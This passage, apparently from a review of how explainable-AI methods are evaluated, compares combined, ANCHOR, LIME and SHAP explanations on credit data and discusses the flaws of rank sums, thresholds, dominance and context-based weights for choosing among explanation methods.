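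Chatterjee and colleagues checked the metrics against conventional versions on 300 explanations, and the complexity metrics correlated at 0.56 to 0.78. The explanations came from all three methods, so a general difference between ANCHOR and the other two could account for much of the correlation.

### Results on the credit data

The main experiments used random forests (models that combine many decision trees) and three credit datasets. Chatterjee and colleagues explained ten decisions from each dataset and ranked the four explanations of each decision on every metric. The table gives the average ranks, where 1 is best and 4 is worst.

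| Dataset and metric | Combined | ANCHOR | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, complexity | 1.6 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| German, stability | 2.4 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| German, faithfulness | 2.1 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Taiwan, complexity | 1.8 | 1.5 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Taiwan, stability | 2.9 | 4.0 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Taiwan, faithfulness | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| PAKDD2010, complexity | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
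| PAKDD2010, stability | 2.0 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| PAKDD2010, faithfulness | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

They mainly wanted the combined explanation never to be the worst on any metric. It achieved this on the German and Taiwan data, but on PAKDD2010 it tied for worst on faithfulness, and it was worst on its own when they replaced TOPSIS with a similar formula. These failures may be due to chance, because their significance tests found no differences in faithfulness between any of the methods on the credit data. For the same reason, its good faithfulness ranks are also weak evidence.

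The combined explanation has little or no overall advantage over SHAP. The three average ranks add up to 6.1 for the combined explanation and 6.4 for SHAP on the German data, 6.9 and 6.4 on Taiwan, and 6.4 and 6.5 on PAKDD2010. Without the complexity metric, SHAP leads on all three datasets, by 1.5 to 1.9.

That metric is also why they prefer the weighted sum to Condorcet, a voting rule that compares features two at a time. They tested both rules on five inputs from each of five datasets, including two on health. The combined explanation's average ranks across the datasets were almost the same under both rules for stability (2.65 and 2.64) and faithfulness (2.3 and 2.4). For complexity, they were 1.5 with the weighted sum and 4.0 with Condorcet. This difference may show only that the two rules leave different numbers of ties.

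### What a rank sum hides

Rank sums have another problem even when every metric is sound. This table gives invented scores for three explanation methods on five properties, with ranks in brackets. Higher scores are better.

| Property | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.70 (2) | 0.80 (1) | 0.60 (3) |
| Completeness | 0.60 (2) | 0.70 (1) | 0.50 (3) |
| Continuity | 0.70 (2) | 0.80 (1) | 0.60 (3) |
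| Compactness | 0.80 (1) | 0.60 (3) | 0.70 (2) |
| Coherence | 0.70 (1) | 0.50 (3) | 0.60 (2) |
| Rank sum | 8 | 9 | 13 |

A wins because it has the lowest rank sum. If the developers of C withdraw it, B moves up from third to second on compactness and coherence, and its sum falls to 7. A still has 8, so B now wins, although no score has changed and nobody would have chosen C.

The reversal happens because C lies between A and B on two properties, so B ranks two places below A on each instead of one. The mean ranks in LATEC have the same weakness, since a mean rank is a rank sum divided by the number of metrics. TOPSIS uses scores instead of ranks, but its best and worst values come from the methods being compared, so removing one method can change the weights of the others.

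### Thresholds and unbeaten methods

A bank could avoid this by setting a minimum score for each property. If compactness must be at least 0.65, B fails whether or not C is present. If correctness must also be at least 0.75, A and C fail too, so none of the three is good enough. A rank sum can't show that all three fail, because it always produces a winner or a tie.

If a method must meet every threshold, the order of the tests affects only how much testing is needed. The order Lago and colleagues propose is therefore harmless in itself, but any threshold for plausibility will exclude some truthful explanations of flawed models. Thresholds also need a justification, and they are meaningful only for fixed settings, since changing the baseline value can move a deletion score across the threshold.

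Another option is to discard any method that another method beats on every property. In the example, A beats C on all five, leaving A and B. Withdrawing C from the comparison would not change which methods remain, and the bank needs neither weights nor a common scale. On the German data, the combined explanation beats ANCHOR and LIME on all three average ranks, so only the combined explanation and SHAP remain. The bank then has to choose between a better complexity score and greater stability.

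The drawback is that one good score is enough to keep a method from being ruled out. On the Taiwan data, ANCHOR was the least stable of the four methods for every decision. It is not ruled out because it did best on complexity, a metric that depends only on ties. The more metrics a bank uses, the fewer methods it can rule out this way.

### Weights for different uses

To choose between A and B, the bank has to decide which properties matter more for its purpose. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 lay people with investment experience to rate 12 criteria from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important). Participants rated each criterion separately for several uses, such as making decisions with a model's help and auditing a model.

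| Property | Decision support | Model auditing |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4.22 | 4.66 |
| Completeness | 3.34 | 4.28 |
| Continuity | 3.88 | 3.97 |
| Compactness | 3.09 | 2.84 |
| Coherence | 3.43 | 3.27 |

The ratings differed significantly between uses. The experts' ratings did not differ significantly between five applications, which included loans and medical diagnosis. But each expert rated only one application, so each application had only about seven raters, and a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

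Liao and colleagues suggest basing weights on these ratings and calculating a weighted sum of scores for each use. With the ratings themselves as weights, A's weighted average for decision support is 0.699 and B's is 0.690. For auditing, A's is 0.692 and B's is 0.696. The same bank might therefore give its loan officers explanations from A and its auditors explanations from B.

The margins are tiny because the ratings are all fairly high. Correctness gets 23.5% of the total weight for decision support and 24.5% for auditing, compared with 20% under equal weights. A criterion that everyone rated "not important" would still get a weight of 1. Subtracting 1 from every rating would reduce that weight to 0, and it increases B's lead for auditing from 0.004 to 0.012. The ratings do not determine whether subtracting 1 is right, just as user studies did not determine the weights in POE. Liao and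 colleagues also warn that their samples were small and that people's opinions may not match their behaviour.

Their results are more useful for deciding what to measure. Participants rated compactness last of the 12 criteria for decision support, yet a complexity metric has a third of the weight in the credit procedure. Across all uses, the criteria rated highest after correctness were "translucence", which means that an explanation makes its own limits clear, and communicating the model's uncertainty. The medical scorecard has a section for an explanation method's limitations, but neither criterion is among those in the mammography or credit studies, so a weighted sum of the available scores would leave both out.

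Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) also use context to decide what to measure. For *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, they reviewed 82 studies in which people evaluated explanations from working AI systems, and looked for connections between the properties of explanations and other parts of users' experience. From these they developed guidelines for choosing what to measure according to the system and its users. They note that most papers measure understanding, trust and performance, whatever the system is for.

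They also argue that researchers can't judge explanations in healthcare by comparing them with a dataset of known answers, because an explanation's success depends on its user and context. This argument is right about usefulness but too strong for correctness, which researchers can test without users, for example with synthetic data.
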